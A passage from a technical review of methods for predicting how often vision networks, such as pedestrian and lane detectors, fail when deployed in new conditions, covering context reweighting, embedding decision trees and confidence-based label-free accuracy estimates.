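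*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) ranks factors by their influence on whether detectors miss pedestrians. It covers three camera detectors and three that use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Weather had little influence, but the images came from only 150 scenes, none with visibility below 6.3 km or rain above 3.4 mm per hour. Fog usually means visibility under half a kilometre, so the low ranking doesn't show that fog is harmless. If engineers know that a condition will become common in use, they should keep it on their list of conditions that matter, whatever its score, and collect test data for it.

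### Deciding how many features to keep

To choose the number of features, O'Brien and colleagues randomly split the test data in half, estimated the miss rate in each context from one half, and predicted the overall miss rate in the other. They did this 50 times for each number of features from one to six. Three features gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points. Ten levels of brightness, two positions and three types of scene make 60 contexts.

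This check penalises long lists of features, because they leave contexts empty, but it is much weaker evidence that three features are enough. Two random halves of the same data have nearly the same mix of conditions, so the overall miss rate of the first half would predict the second fairly well without any features. For 11,653 independent pedestrians and a recall between 50% and 65%, the average error of that prediction would be about 0.7 points, hardly worse than 0.63. A harder check would give the second half a different mix, for example by including three times as many night images.

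### Predictions for new conditions in the same collection

The main experiment did change the mix. The researchers took a pretrained Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, and counted a pedestrian as detected if the detector was more than 50% confident and its box overlapped the labelled one well enough. They ignored pedestrians smaller than 300 pixels. From the other 70,000 Berkeley images they made four new domains: small groups by day, large groups (five or more people) by day, small groups at night and large groups at night. For each domain they made separate predictions for pedestrians in the road and for everyone else, eight in all.

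The observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%. It was about 20 points higher for pedestrians in the road, who tend to be closer to the car and nearer the centre of the image, than for the others. The predictions were off by 2 to 5 points for pedestrians in the road and by about 0.5 to 2.5 points for the rest. An error of 5 points is small compared with a range of 40, so the three features captured much of what changed between the domains. Group size was not one of the three, so the experiment also tested whether a missing feature would spoil the predictions, and here it made them only slightly worse.

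The conditions were favourable in other ways, though. The test images and the new domains came from the same collection, and the weights were exact, as they had been for the robot arm, because the researchers calculated them by counting the pedestrians in each context in the new domain's labelled images.

One of the eight comparisons has almost no value as evidence, because only one of the 70,000 images showed a large group in the road at night. If that image contained five people, the observed recall could only be a multiple of 20%, and even a perfect method's prediction might be off by 10 points. O'Brien and colleagues call this prediction the only one with a significant error. That leaves three useful comparisons for pedestrians in the road, the people a car is most likely to hit.

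### Treating untested contexts as certain failures

All four predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low. This is the safe kind of error, because the detector finds more people than the developers promised. The predictions were low partly because the researchers deliberately assumed that the detector would miss everyone in any context with no test pedestrians. Using the average recall for those contexts instead would reward developers for not testing difficult conditions.

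If a share u of the pedestrians encountered in use falls in untested contexts, and the detector actually finds a fraction r of them, the prediction is too low by u × r. At a recall of 80%, an error of 2 to 5 points requires only about 2.5% to 6% of pedestrians to be in untested contexts. Untested contexts were much more likely for pedestrians in the road, because the test images contained only 484 such pedestrians, compared with 11,169 others. Each group has 30 contexts, so the average context held about 16 pedestrians in the road, compared with 372 for the other group.

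However, scarce data does not always make a prediction more cautious. The rule assumes a 100% miss rate only in contexts with no test data, so a single detected pedestrian lowers the assumed rate to 0%. A developer who wants a cautious prediction should also use an upper bound on the miss rate in contexts with little test data.

Chance could also have produced errors of this size. If the 484 pedestrians were independent, a recall of about 75% would have a standard error of 2 points before reweighting, which usually increases it. The true standard error is probably higher, because people in the same photograph share its lighting and often block each other from view. All four predictions erred on the safe side, which is encouraging, but they rest on the same 484 pedestrians, so an unrepresentative sample would have shifted them all in the same direction.

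### When the camera or the country changes

O'Brien and colleagues then used the Berkeley test results to predict recall on two other collections. They took 1,031 images from JAAD, which contains video from North America and Europe, mostly shot by day. Cityscapes has 3,475 images from 50 German cities, taken by day in fair weather. The predictions were off by around 10 points, and the smallest error was 5 points, for pedestrians in the road in JAAD.

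The predictions were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes. Overestimates are unsafe because the detector will miss more people than the developer expects. If the predicted recall is 70% and the true figure is 60%, it will miss four people in ten instead of three. The researchers assumed the detector would fail in untested contexts, but this did not prevent the overestimate for Cityscapes, because the error came from contexts they had tested.

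Some of the error may come from the weights. For JAAD, the researchers labelled the type of scene in only 100 images and assumed that brightness and type of scene were independent. Cityscapes offers less of an excuse. Every image there shows a city street, and the researchers measured brightness from the images themselves, so the weights should have been nearly right. The more likely cause is the assumption on which the whole method depends:

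P(missed | context) in testing = P(missed | context) in use

The assumption can fail even if the detector and the mix of contexts stay the same. Suppose that on bright city streets a detector finds 80% of nearby pedestrians and 30% of distant ones. If half the pedestrians in the test images are nearby, its recall is 55%. In a city with wider streets, where 30% of pedestrians are nearby, its recall falls to 45%. The context is still "bright, city street", so the predicted recall is still 55%, which is 10 points too high.

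Adding distance to the list would fix that example, but the effects of a new camera are harder to describe. Brightness is calculated from pixel values, so a dull afternoon filmed by a camera with a longer exposure can fall in the same bin as a sunny one filmed by another camera. Lenses and image processing also alter the patterns that the detector responds to. JAAD and Cityscapes images both have more than twice as many pixels as the Berkeley ones, but the errors went in opposite directions, so resolution alone cannot explain them. The labels may also contribute to the errors, because the Cityscapes boxes come from outlines of each person, and a tighter box changes which detections count as correct.

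Two collections are weak evidence that subtracting 10 points from every prediction would give a developer enough of a safety margin on a third, and the method doesn't indicate beforehand whether a prediction will be too high or too low. O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* that context features miss changes in the camera and in the structure of images, and they use unlabelled images from the new domain instead.

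### Predicting whether the detector will find one particular pedestrian

Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, tried to predict whether a detector would find each individual car, cyclist or pedestrian in an image. They used nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, because it describes each object in far more detail than the Berkeley collection does. They started with 22 features, including size, occlusion, distance and the direction an object faces, and kept 15 after dropping those that largely duplicated others.

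They trained a random forest instead of dividing the images into contexts. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which reaches an answer through a series of questions such as "is the box smaller than 400 pixels?", and the forest combines the trees' answers by vote. A tree includes a question only where it helps, so a forest can use 15 features without needing a test for every combination. The forest also gives an answer for combinations that no test covered, with no indication that the answer is a guess.

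The forest for one detector, RetinaNet, correctly predicted whether the detector would find an object for 82.6% of the objects. Always predicting "detected" would have been right for 69%. The forest predicted 72.6% of the misses but failed to predict the rest, which is too many for a safety system that relies on it to identify when the detector will fail.

The same figures give a much better prediction of overall recall. The forest wrongly predicted that 3,046 missed objects would be detected and that 3,195 detected objects would be missed. These errors almost cancel, so the predicted recall is 68.7% and the actual recall is 69.1%. This shows why O'Brien and colleagues could predict averages to within a few points with only three features, while Ponn and colleagues got one object in six wrong with 15. The errors cancel because the forest was trained on objects with the same mix of conditions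 as the test objects. In a new city, one kind of error could grow faster than the other.

Ponn and colleagues also found that an object's size in the image mattered most, with recall rising from 0% for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for large ones. The nine Berkeley features included neither size nor occlusion. Both could easily vary unnoticed within a context, and that variation could differ from one country to another. But they are awkward to use for a forecast, because a developer can look up how often it gets dark in Seattle but not how large pedestrians there will appear on camera.

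Their results also suggest that a detector can miss many more objects in a collection of images it was not trained on. A Faster R-CNN that had never trained on nuScenes images found 46% of the objects in them, and 67% after further training on nuScenes. Some of that gain may reflect different definitions of the object classes, but the researchers conclude that developers should at least retrain a detector before using it in another country. The developers would then have to measure the miss rate in every context again.

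### Finding features that nobody has listed

A ranking can only include features that someone has recorded, and the features that matter vary with the task. In underwater object detection, *Why Domain Matters* (2026) finds that visibility strongly affects performance, while the gap between bright and dark images is only 4 to 5 points. Rankings can also differ between networks for the same task. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that distance and apparent size mattered most for camera detectors, while lidar detectors depended more on whether a pedestrian was moving. One of the three lidar detectors behaved quite differently from the other two, and its feature ranking changed with the statistical method.

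Recent work uses general-purpose AI models to label many more features than would be practical to label by hand. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images to short descriptions, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age, skin colour and clothing. A search program then looked for attributes and pairs of attributes for which the detector missed unusually many pedestrians. For a Faster R-CNN trained on Berkeley images, the worst of the top five groups contained 14% of the pedestrians, and the detector missed an estimated 22% of that group, compared with about 6% overall. The researchers had excluded small pedestrians, so distance alone does not explain the weakness.

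Wrong labels make such groups look safer than they are. Suppose a detector misses 50% of pedestrians at night and 10% by day, and one label in five is wrong in each group. The images labelled "night" will then show a miss rate of

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

and those labelled "day" will show 18%. A developer who used these rates for a city with much more night driving would predict too few misses. If people check a sample of the labels, one can solve the two equations backwards and recover 50% and 10%. Gannamaneni and colleagues do this with about 60 checked images per attribute. In a test on celebrity photographs, a network failed to recognise 69% of women in hats as people. With CLIP's labels the figure appeared to be 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. The simple correction assumes that the network fails equally often on correctly and wrongly labelled images, which the researchers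 found is not always true. A blurred pedestrian, for instance, may be hard for both models.

Newer models can handle longer lists. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise 232 road signs, markings, weather conditions and other elements of a design domain without special training for the task. The best model named the right element in 73% of the images. The researchers consider this too low for use in a moving car but good enough for work such as checking a route beforehand, where people can correct mistakes. Better models have appeared since, so the figure is probably out of date. But the test was easy in some respects, because the researchers picked images that showed each element clearly, mostly in daylight.

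All these labels come from a list that somebody wrote. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model propose conditions in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits the description, and a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. The method produced 102 candidate conditions, 74% of which matched failure patterns that experts had identified, and it found 90% of the experts' patterns. A method that combined simple tags produced 3,666 candidates, 36% of which matched, and found 71% of the patterns. Both methods' results are inflated because the benchmark contains only errors that fit one of the experts' patterns. Zhang and colleagues caution that failures may stay hidden when the data contain few examples, and that no automatic list is sure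 to be complete.

Conditions like these are more useful for repairing a detector than for predicting its recall in a new city. Reweighting requires every situation to fall in exactly one context, but these conditions can overlap, as when a bicycle is behind a person in the dark. The developers must also know how often each condition occurs in use. They can look up Seattle's hours of darkness in November in public records, but not how often a person there stands in front of a bicycle.

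## Unlabelled photographs: predicting errors from a network's internal features

Photographs of Seattle are easier to get than statistics on how often each condition occurs there. A car with a human driver can collect thousands of photographs in a day, but paying people to mark the pedestrians in them is the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues designed their 2022 method to work without those labels or any description of the weather or the streets.

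### What the embedding contains

A network's last layer makes the decision, and the list of numbers that enters it is the image's embedding. Of the three networks that O'Brien and colleagues used, VGG and AlexNet have embeddings of 4,096 numbers, and DenseNet has embeddings of 1,664. The last layer only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results, so anything about the image that affects the decision must also affect the embedding.

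This is why the embedding might reveal changes that context features miss. A new camera that slightly blurs edges doesn't change the recorded brightness, weather or type of scene. But if the blur changes the network's decisions, it must also change the embedding.

### From embeddings to a predicted failure rate

The method starts with labelled test images from the old domain. For a yes-or-no task such as "is there a pedestrian in this picture?", each image has one of four outcomes: the network correctly reports a pedestrian (a true positive), correctly reports none (a true negative), raises a false alarm (a false positive) or misses a pedestrian (a false negative). Distinguishing the two kinds of error matters in medicine, where missing a melanoma is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

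O'Brien and colleagues then fit a decision tree that sorts the test images by outcome. Each question concerns one number in the embedding, such as "is number 212 above 0.7?", and the fitting program picks the question whose answer gives the most information about the outcome. An image goes through at most ten questions before it reaches an end point, called a leaf. The leaves serve the same purpose as the contexts in the earlier method, but the tree, like those in a random forest, does not need a test for every combination of features.

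For each leaf, the researchers record the share of test images with each outcome, and the smallest and largest test values of every number used in the questions leading to that leaf. They then send the unlabelled images from the new domain down the tree. If any of those numbers for an image falls outside the range recorded at its leaf, they count the image's outcome as unknown. For the rest, they reweight the test results as before, treating each leaf as a region and weighting it by the share of new images there.

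A made-up tree with three leaves shows how this works:

| | Share of test images | Failure rate in tests | Share of new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 60% | 2% | 30% |
| Leaf B | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Leaf C | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Outside the tested ranges | – | unknown | 15% |

The failure rate in the tests was 8.2%. The predicted rate in the new domain is 12.1% (0.6% + 3.5% + 8%) if the network gets all the unknown images right, and 27.1% if it gets them all wrong.

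### Fifteen combinations of network and data

O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, each with all three networks. For pedestrians, they tested on small pictures cut out of the Berkeley images and predicted performance on similar pictures from JAAD and Cityscapes. This is easier than the detection task in their earlier work, because the network only has to classify a picture, not find a person in a whole street scene. For melanoma, they tested on one collection of skin photographs, HAM, and predicted performance on another, ISIC. The third task was to tell animals from objects. The test images all showed daytime scenes, while the new collections were CODaN, which included night scenes, and CIFAR-10, whose images had a third of the resolution. Across the three tasks, the five new collections and three networks gave 15 combinations.

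The method predicted DenseNet's failure rate on JAAD well. Its estimate was 10%, or 21% with the unknown images counted as failures, and the actual rate was 12%. If the 10% was right for the images inside the tested ranges, the network failed on roughly a fifth of the unknown ones, a higher rate than on the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues claim that their new method predicts best in 13 of the 15 combinations. Six of those 13 are the animal tasks, where they had no labelled conditions and so could not run their earlier context-based method for comparison. In the other nine combinations, the new method did better seven times, once by 0.985 to 0.984. For each comparison, they also used the better of the new method's two scores, one counting unknown images as correct and the other counting them as failures. If unknown images always count as failures, as a cautious assessor would treat them, the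 new method wins three of the nine comparisons, ties one and loses five.

Counting unknown images as correct gave the better score in all six pedestrian combinations, but counting them as failures was better in all six animal combinations, and nobody could have known beforehand which to choose. Still, the new method did about as well as the context-based method without having its information about the mix of conditions and classes in each new collection. In the version of the paper published in 2023, O'Brien and colleagues compare the method with other recent ones and claim the best average performance instead of a number of wins.

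### Where the predictions missed

The F1 scores overstate how accurate the predictions of failure were. The published figures fit a formula that divides twice the smaller of the predicted and actual success rates by their sum. If the predicted success rate is 98% and the actual rate is 80%, the network fails on 20% of images instead of 2%, ten times as often as predicted, but the score is still 1.60 / 1.78, or 0.90.

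That is about what happened with AlexNet on CODaN, where it failed on 20% of the images. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the method did not predict a high failure rate. The method labelled 15% of the images unknown. Working back from the scores gives a predicted failure rate of about 2%, or 17% if the unknown images are counted as failures, which is still too low. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet failed on 15% of the images and the predicted rate was again about 2%, but counting the unknown images as failures brought the prediction almost exactly to the actual rate.

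The same arithmetic shows a larger prediction error on the ISIC skin photographs. DenseNet failed on about 41% of them, while the method predicted failure on about 12% before counting the unknowns. The context-based method's prediction was much closer.

One possible cause is a change in how common melanoma is. Suppose the network classifies all 100 test images in a leaf as melanoma and is right about 60 of them, a failure rate of 40%. In a clinic where melanoma is a sixth as common relative to harmless spots, the same leaf would receive 10 melanomas for every 40 harmless spots, and the failure rate would be 80%. None of these images would count as unknown, because their features match those of the tested images. The assumption that fails here is that the relation between features and labels stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes this assumption as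 common to methods that estimate performance without new labels.

Another weakness is that O'Brien and colleagues calculated each leaf's failure rate from the same images they had used to grow the tree. A tree can fit a tight boundary around a handful of failures that have little in common, and few new failures will fall inside it. Growing the tree on half the test images and calculating the rates on the other half would avoid this, but would leave fewer images in each leaf.

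The researchers also used the tree to pick out individual mistakes by rejecting every image that reached a leaf with a failure rate above 50%. Rejecting these images gave a worse score than keeping all the network's answers in ten of the 15 combinations, but it helped in four of the six where the network failed on at least 15% of images. The two exceptions were AlexNet on CODaN and CIFAR-10, where most failures lay outside the tested ranges.

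### What the unknown share offers an assessor

O'Brien and colleagues suggest using the share of unknown images to judge whether a network has had enough tests, and the right ones. The other methods covered so far can also leave situations untested, but they need someone to define the situations first. This method gives an assessor a figure from raw photographs. If the limit for DenseNet on JAAD were a 15% failure rate, the predicted range of 10% to 21% would not show whether the network met it, and the assessor could ask for more evidence before approving the network.

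Labels would be most useful for the unknown images. In a sample of 1,000 images with 11% unknown, people would need to label only 110 to replace the widest part of the range with a measurement. They should also label some of the other 890, because the melanoma example shows that a leaf's failure rate can change too.

Some images will come out as unknown even if nothing has changed. If a leaf holds 100 test images, the next image from the same source has a chance of up to 2 in 101 of falling outside the range for any one number, and a chance of up to almost 20% of falling outside at least one of ten ranges. With 1,000 test images at the leaf, the chance for ten ranges is at most 2%. So if 15% of new images are unknown, the cause could be a new kind of street or just leaves with few test images. To tell which, the assessor can run a second set of images from the old domain through the tree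 and count how many come out as unknown.

The ranges can also be too generous. They cover at most ten numbers out of 1,664 or 4,096, and an image can be very unusual in all the others. The ranges are also set separately for each number. If two numbers always rise and fall together in the test images, a new image with one high and the other low is unlike anything tested, but it still falls within both ranges. O'Brien and colleagues describe the tested region as a convex hull, which would normally fit more closely around the test images than the box these ranges form. They suggest that measuring the distance to the test images might work better.

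### Familiar embeddings with wrong answers, and the reverse

Measuring distance would not help when a network represents a new object much like a familiar one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its embeddings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because its training had not required it to tell the two apart. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

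Li and colleagues found that, with larger networks, using only the most relevant parts of the embedding improved the score by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant parts differed from one kind of new image to another, so a developer can't choose them without examples of the new images. The decision tree has a similar limitation, because it selects the numbers that explained failures in the old domain.

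Some training methods make the problem worse. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, studied skin-lesion classifiers that had been trained to make two collections of photographs indistinguishable. Developers use such training to help a network work well at a new clinic. Photographs from the second collection were then closer to the training data than held-back photographs from the first, with a typical squared distance of about 9 compared with 14. Distance did worse than guessing at separating the two collections, scoring about 0.40. The embeddings still contained the difference between the collections, since classifiers trained with examples from both could detect it fairly well. This is an extreme case, because the training was designed to hide that difference, but an assessor who sees a low unknown share should ask whether the developers trained the network this way.

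The opposite error is to treat harmless differences as signs of trouble. Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tried to find driving videos worth a human reviewer's time by measuring how badly a program predicted the embeddings of hidden parts of the picture. The method seemed to work well when the interesting videos came from different collections than the routine ones, with an average precision of 0.89 against 0.50 for guessing. When both kinds came from one collection, the figure was 0.29 against 0.24. The method had mostly detected differences between collections, such as camera and colour. A simple classifier trained with labels on the same embeddings reached 0.50, about twice the 0.24 expected from guessing.

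That last result supports O'Brien and colleagues' design, since their tree learns from labelled successes and failures rather than from unfamiliarity alone. The unknown share, however, measures only unfamiliarity. A new camera could put many images outside the tested ranges without causing any extra errors.

### The cost of features without names

The prediction depends on having photographs that represent the conditions of use, because no public record shows how often number 212 in an embedding exceeds 0.7 in Seattle. Photographs taken in July would give the wrong mix for November, and the tree could not correct for this. A developer also cannot state a limit on number 212 in the operational design domain, or tell a test driver to find conditions in which it is high. The developer can look through the images at a leaf, but can only guess what they have in common.

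Named features can also point to the cause of a failure. O'Brien and colleagues applied their ranking of context features to a melanoma classifier and found that colour saturation, which has no clinical meaning, affected its accuracy. They predicted that the classifier would do badly on photographs from elsewhere, and further tests confirmed this. A developer could respond by collecting more varied photographs. A method that relies on embeddings might predict the same drop in accuracy without indicating how to address it.

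### Newer ways to handle what the tests did not cover

Counting every unknown image as a failure gives a wide range. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, look for a less extreme worst case, building on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg. They train a second network, the critic, to agree with the original on images from the old domain and disagree with it as often as possible on images from the new one. The critic stands in for the least favourable set of right answers that still fits the tests. The bound is

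error in the new domain ≤ error in tests + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on test images) + sampling allowance

If the network is wrong on 5% of the test images, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of the test images and 16% of the new ones, the bound is 20% plus the allowance. With 10,000 images from each domain and 95% confidence, the allowance is 2.7 points.

Mishra and Liu add another classifier that tries to tell which domain each image came from. Where it can't, because a new image resembles the tested ones, the critic's disagreement counts for little. This gave tighter bounds that still held reliably in their experiments. They note that many earlier estimators are accurate on average but often overestimate performance when the shift is large. Their own bound depends on two assumptions. The true answers must be no less favourable to the network than the critic's, and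 errors on familiar-looking images must be no more common than in the tests. The melanoma leaf would break the second assumption.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that no reweighting method can be expected to give an accurate estimate if no single model could do well in both domains. They designed their own method for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records, rather than for images.

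Other researchers try to predict performance before anyone has collected images from the new domain. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* reports that networks tend to perform worse on new classes of image when their embeddings of familiar classes vary in fewer independent ways. This correlation could help a developer choose between two networks, but it does not give the failure rate of either one in Seattle.

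The signals from the network under test can become misleading when the data change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reduces the dependence on them by adding a second model with much broader training and combining the two models' predictions into a reference for estimating accuracy. A broadly trained model has learned to tell dogs from cats, so it could reveal an error that isn't visible in the smaller network's embedding. The combined estimates were generally better than those of existing methods. However, the second model can also be wrong about the new domain, and its confidence may match its accuracy as poorly as the first model's does.

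## Lane detection and radar: estimating accuracy from a network's own outputs

Label-free performance estimation means estimating a network's accuracy on new data without knowing the right answers. Most research on it uses the network's confidence, which is simpler than embeddings. A classifier usually ends by turning its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.93 for "pedestrian" and 0.07 for "no pedestrian", and the largest of these is its confidence in its answer. If confidence drops when the cars move from Palo Alto to Seattle, accuracy has probably dropped too, and developers can measure the drop in confidence without labelling any photographs.

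### Three ways to turn confidence into a prediction

Suppose a network is 90% accurate on its test images, with an average confidence of 96%. On unlabelled images from a new city, its average confidence is 91%. The oldest method, average confidence, takes that figure at face value:

predicted accuracy = average confidence on the new images

This gives 91%, which is hard to believe, because the network's confidence was already 6 points too high in the tests. Difference of confidences, from the 2021 paper *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, starts from the test accuracy and subtracts the drop in confidence:

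predicted accuracy = test accuracy − (average confidence in tests − average confidence on the new images)

The prediction is now 90% − 5%, or 85%. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced averaging with counting. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. Choose a threshold t so that the share of test images with confidence below t equals the error rate in the tests.
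2. Predict that the error rate on the new images equals the share of them with confidence below t.

Because the network was wrong on 10% of the test images, the developers set t, perhaps at 0.8, so that 10% of all the test images scored below it. If 25% of the new images score below 0.8, the predicted accuracy is 75%.

The three predictions use the same outputs but differ by up to 16 points. If the confidence for one image falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the average confidence barely changes, but the threshold method counts one more error.

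Developers often calibrate the network first. The usual technique, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on the test images. If the match is exact, the average confidence and difference of confidences methods give the same prediction. In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared the methods on calibrated networks, using new collections of photographs for ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The best version of the threshold method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for the other two methods.

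Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 small pictures and reports a pedestrian in 90 of them. It gives "pedestrian" an average probability of 0.9 in those 90 and 0.02 in the other 910. If those probabilities are right, it has found 81 pedestrians and missed about 18. Its accuracy is 97%, even though its recall, the share of pedestrians it found, is only 82%.

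Estimating recall this way requires good probabilities for the rare class, and a single correction for all classes doesn't provide them. Networks trained mostly on one class tend to be overconfident about that class and underconfident about the rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several kinds of confidence score. They report 43% smaller estimation errors than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. Their method is intended mainly for changes in image acquisition, such as different scanner settings at another hospital, and they still calibrate on labelled images from the old domain.

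### Comparing several networks

A different method uses how often networks agree with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues that when many networks' accuracy on an old test set is plotted against their accuracy on a new one, the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line. This line can be used to estimate a network's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the old one, but fitting it requires labels for the new set.

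Baek and colleagues found that the agreement between pairs of networks, meaning the share of images on which both give the same answer, often falls on nearly the same line. Agreement requires no labels. The line has the form

z(new) = a × z(old) + b

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, which makes the line straighter. The developers measure agreement on old and new images for many pairs, fit a and b, and then put in a network's test accuracy.

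For a new set of photographs modelled on the CIFAR-10 test images, the agreement line had slope a = 0.857 and intercept b = −0.205. A network with 95% accuracy on the old images has z = 1.645. The line predicts z = 1.20 on the new images, or 88.6% accuracy. The line through the networks' actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

Developers can also check the method without labels, because they know not to trust the prediction if the agreement points scatter instead of forming a line. The points scattered for microscope images of cancer tissue and for photographs from wildlife cameras. The predictions there were off by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 12 for thresholded confidence. On most collections where the points formed a line, the error was 2 percentage points or less.

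The method needs at least three networks, but they can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. Using these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on one collection and 3.6 on another. The match between the two lines is an observed pattern that nobody has derived from theory. The match held for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier.

### Why no method works for every shift

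Garg and colleagues also proved that success on benchmarks can't turn into a general guarantee. Take a crude detector that reports a pedestrian whenever a picture contains an upright shape. The developers test it on 1,000 pictures:

| | Upright shape | No upright shape |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 450 | 50 |
| No pedestrian | 150 | 350 |

The detector is right about 800 of them. In a new city, 360 of 1,000 unlabelled pictures contain an upright shape. There are at least two explanations.

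Perhaps the city has fewer upright shapes of every kind, but each is as likely to be a person as before. Then 75% of the 360 pictures with an upright shape contain a pedestrian and 87.5% of the other 640 do not, so the detector is right about 270 + 560 pictures, or 83%. Or perhaps pedestrians and backgrounds look the same as before, but pedestrians are rarer. If only 100 pictures contain a pedestrian, an upright shape appears in 90 of those and in 270 of the 900 others. That also makes 360, but the detector is right about only 90 + 630 pictures, or 72%.

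The pictures are the same in both cases, so the networks' confidence scores and their agreement with one another are the same too. A method that correctly predicts 83% in one case must be wrong in the other. Garg and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy can be worked out only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine how likely each answer is for each new input. Those probabilities would also be enough to build the best possible classifier for the new city, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

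Collecting more unlabelled photographs doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point for a related problem, where more unlabelled data describe the inputs more precisely but can't show which of the possible labellings is true. Checking 50 random photographs by hand would usually be enough, because the two explanations imply 350 and 100 pedestrians per 1,000 photographs.

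### When the network is confidently wrong

The threshold method sets a confidence threshold so that the number of test images below it equals the number of errors, but the images below it needn't be the ones the network got wrong. If the network makes 100 errors on 1,000 test images, 60 of those errors might fall below the threshold, along with 40 correct answers, while the other 40 errors fall above it. The method predicts accuracy in a new city correctly only if the number of correct answers below the threshold still equals the number of errors above it.

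Suppose fog in the new city makes distant pedestrians look like empty road, and the network answers "no pedestrian" with high confidence. Of 1,000 new images, 250 fall below the confidence threshold, and 200 of those are errors. Another 150 errors are above it. The method predicts 75% accuracy, but the actual accuracy is 65%. If all the new errors were above the threshold, the predicted accuracy wouldn't fall at all.

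Garg and colleagues describe a case like this in a simple mathematical model, where a classifier relies on one reliable feature and one accidental one. Their method predicts accuracy correctly when the accidental feature becomes less informative, but it can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values. They also found large errors on real photographs when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes, as when a network trained on some dog breeds is tested on others. On four such collections, the best version of their method was off by 7 to 18 points on average, compared with 22 to 30 when the network's average confidence was used as the estimate.

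Most of these errors are unsafe because they overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that confidence-based methods usually do this, and by more when the true accuracy is lower. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports the same problem beyond images, in networks that classify linked records, where both thresholded confidence and disagreement between networks can overestimate accuracy by a wide margin.

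### Lane detection on unfamiliar roads

Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2025), in *LanePerf*, tried the confidence formulas on lane detection, which a car needs to stay between the lines. Their measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of detected lanes that are real:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Researchers trained a lane detector called CLRNet three times on parts of OpenLane, a collection of driving videos, and tested each version in conditions it had not been trained in.

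| Trained on | F1 in the same conditions | F1 in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Residential streets | 0.60 | Highways 0.60, suburbs 0.57, urban streets 0.41, parking lots 0.37 |
| Clear weather | 0.61 | Fog 0.63, cloud 0.55, overcast 0.54, rain 0.47 |
| Daytime | 0.63 | Night 0.61, dawn or dusk 0.56 |

Fog did not lower the score and night lowered it only a little, but urban streets lowered it by almost a third. A description of the conditions would not have been enough to predict these results.

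Wu and colleagues then predicted the F1 score of each clip of about 200 frames. Predictions from plain average confidence had a mean error of 0.130. Difference of confidences and thresholded confidence, which were meant to improve on it, had larger mean errors of 0.176 and 0.183. The researchers attribute this to the corrections overfitting the familiar conditions.

Average confidence has a more basic weakness for detectors, because it covers only the lanes that the network reports and leaves out those it misses. If a network finds 50 of 100 lanes, reports no false ones, and has an average confidence of 0.9, its predicted F1 score is 0.9 but its actual score is 0.67. The same would happen with missed pedestrians. CLRNet also discarded every lane with a confidence below 0.4, so the predicted score could not fall below 0.4 for any clip with a detected lane, although the actual score in parking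 lots was 0.37.

A clip with no detected lanes causes the opposite problem. Its average confidence defaults to zero because there are no confidence values to average, even though the road may really have no lane markings, as happened in one example when the car was turning.

The researchers' own method, also called LanePerf, trains a second network to predict the F1 score. This network takes CLRNet's internal features for each detected lane (or a placeholder if there are none) and a description of the whole image from CLIP, an image-and-text model. LanePerf's average error was 0.117, about 10% lower than average confidence's, and it was the most accurate method in eight of the ten new conditions. Its error was highest in parking lots, at 0.188, where the lane detector also did worst.

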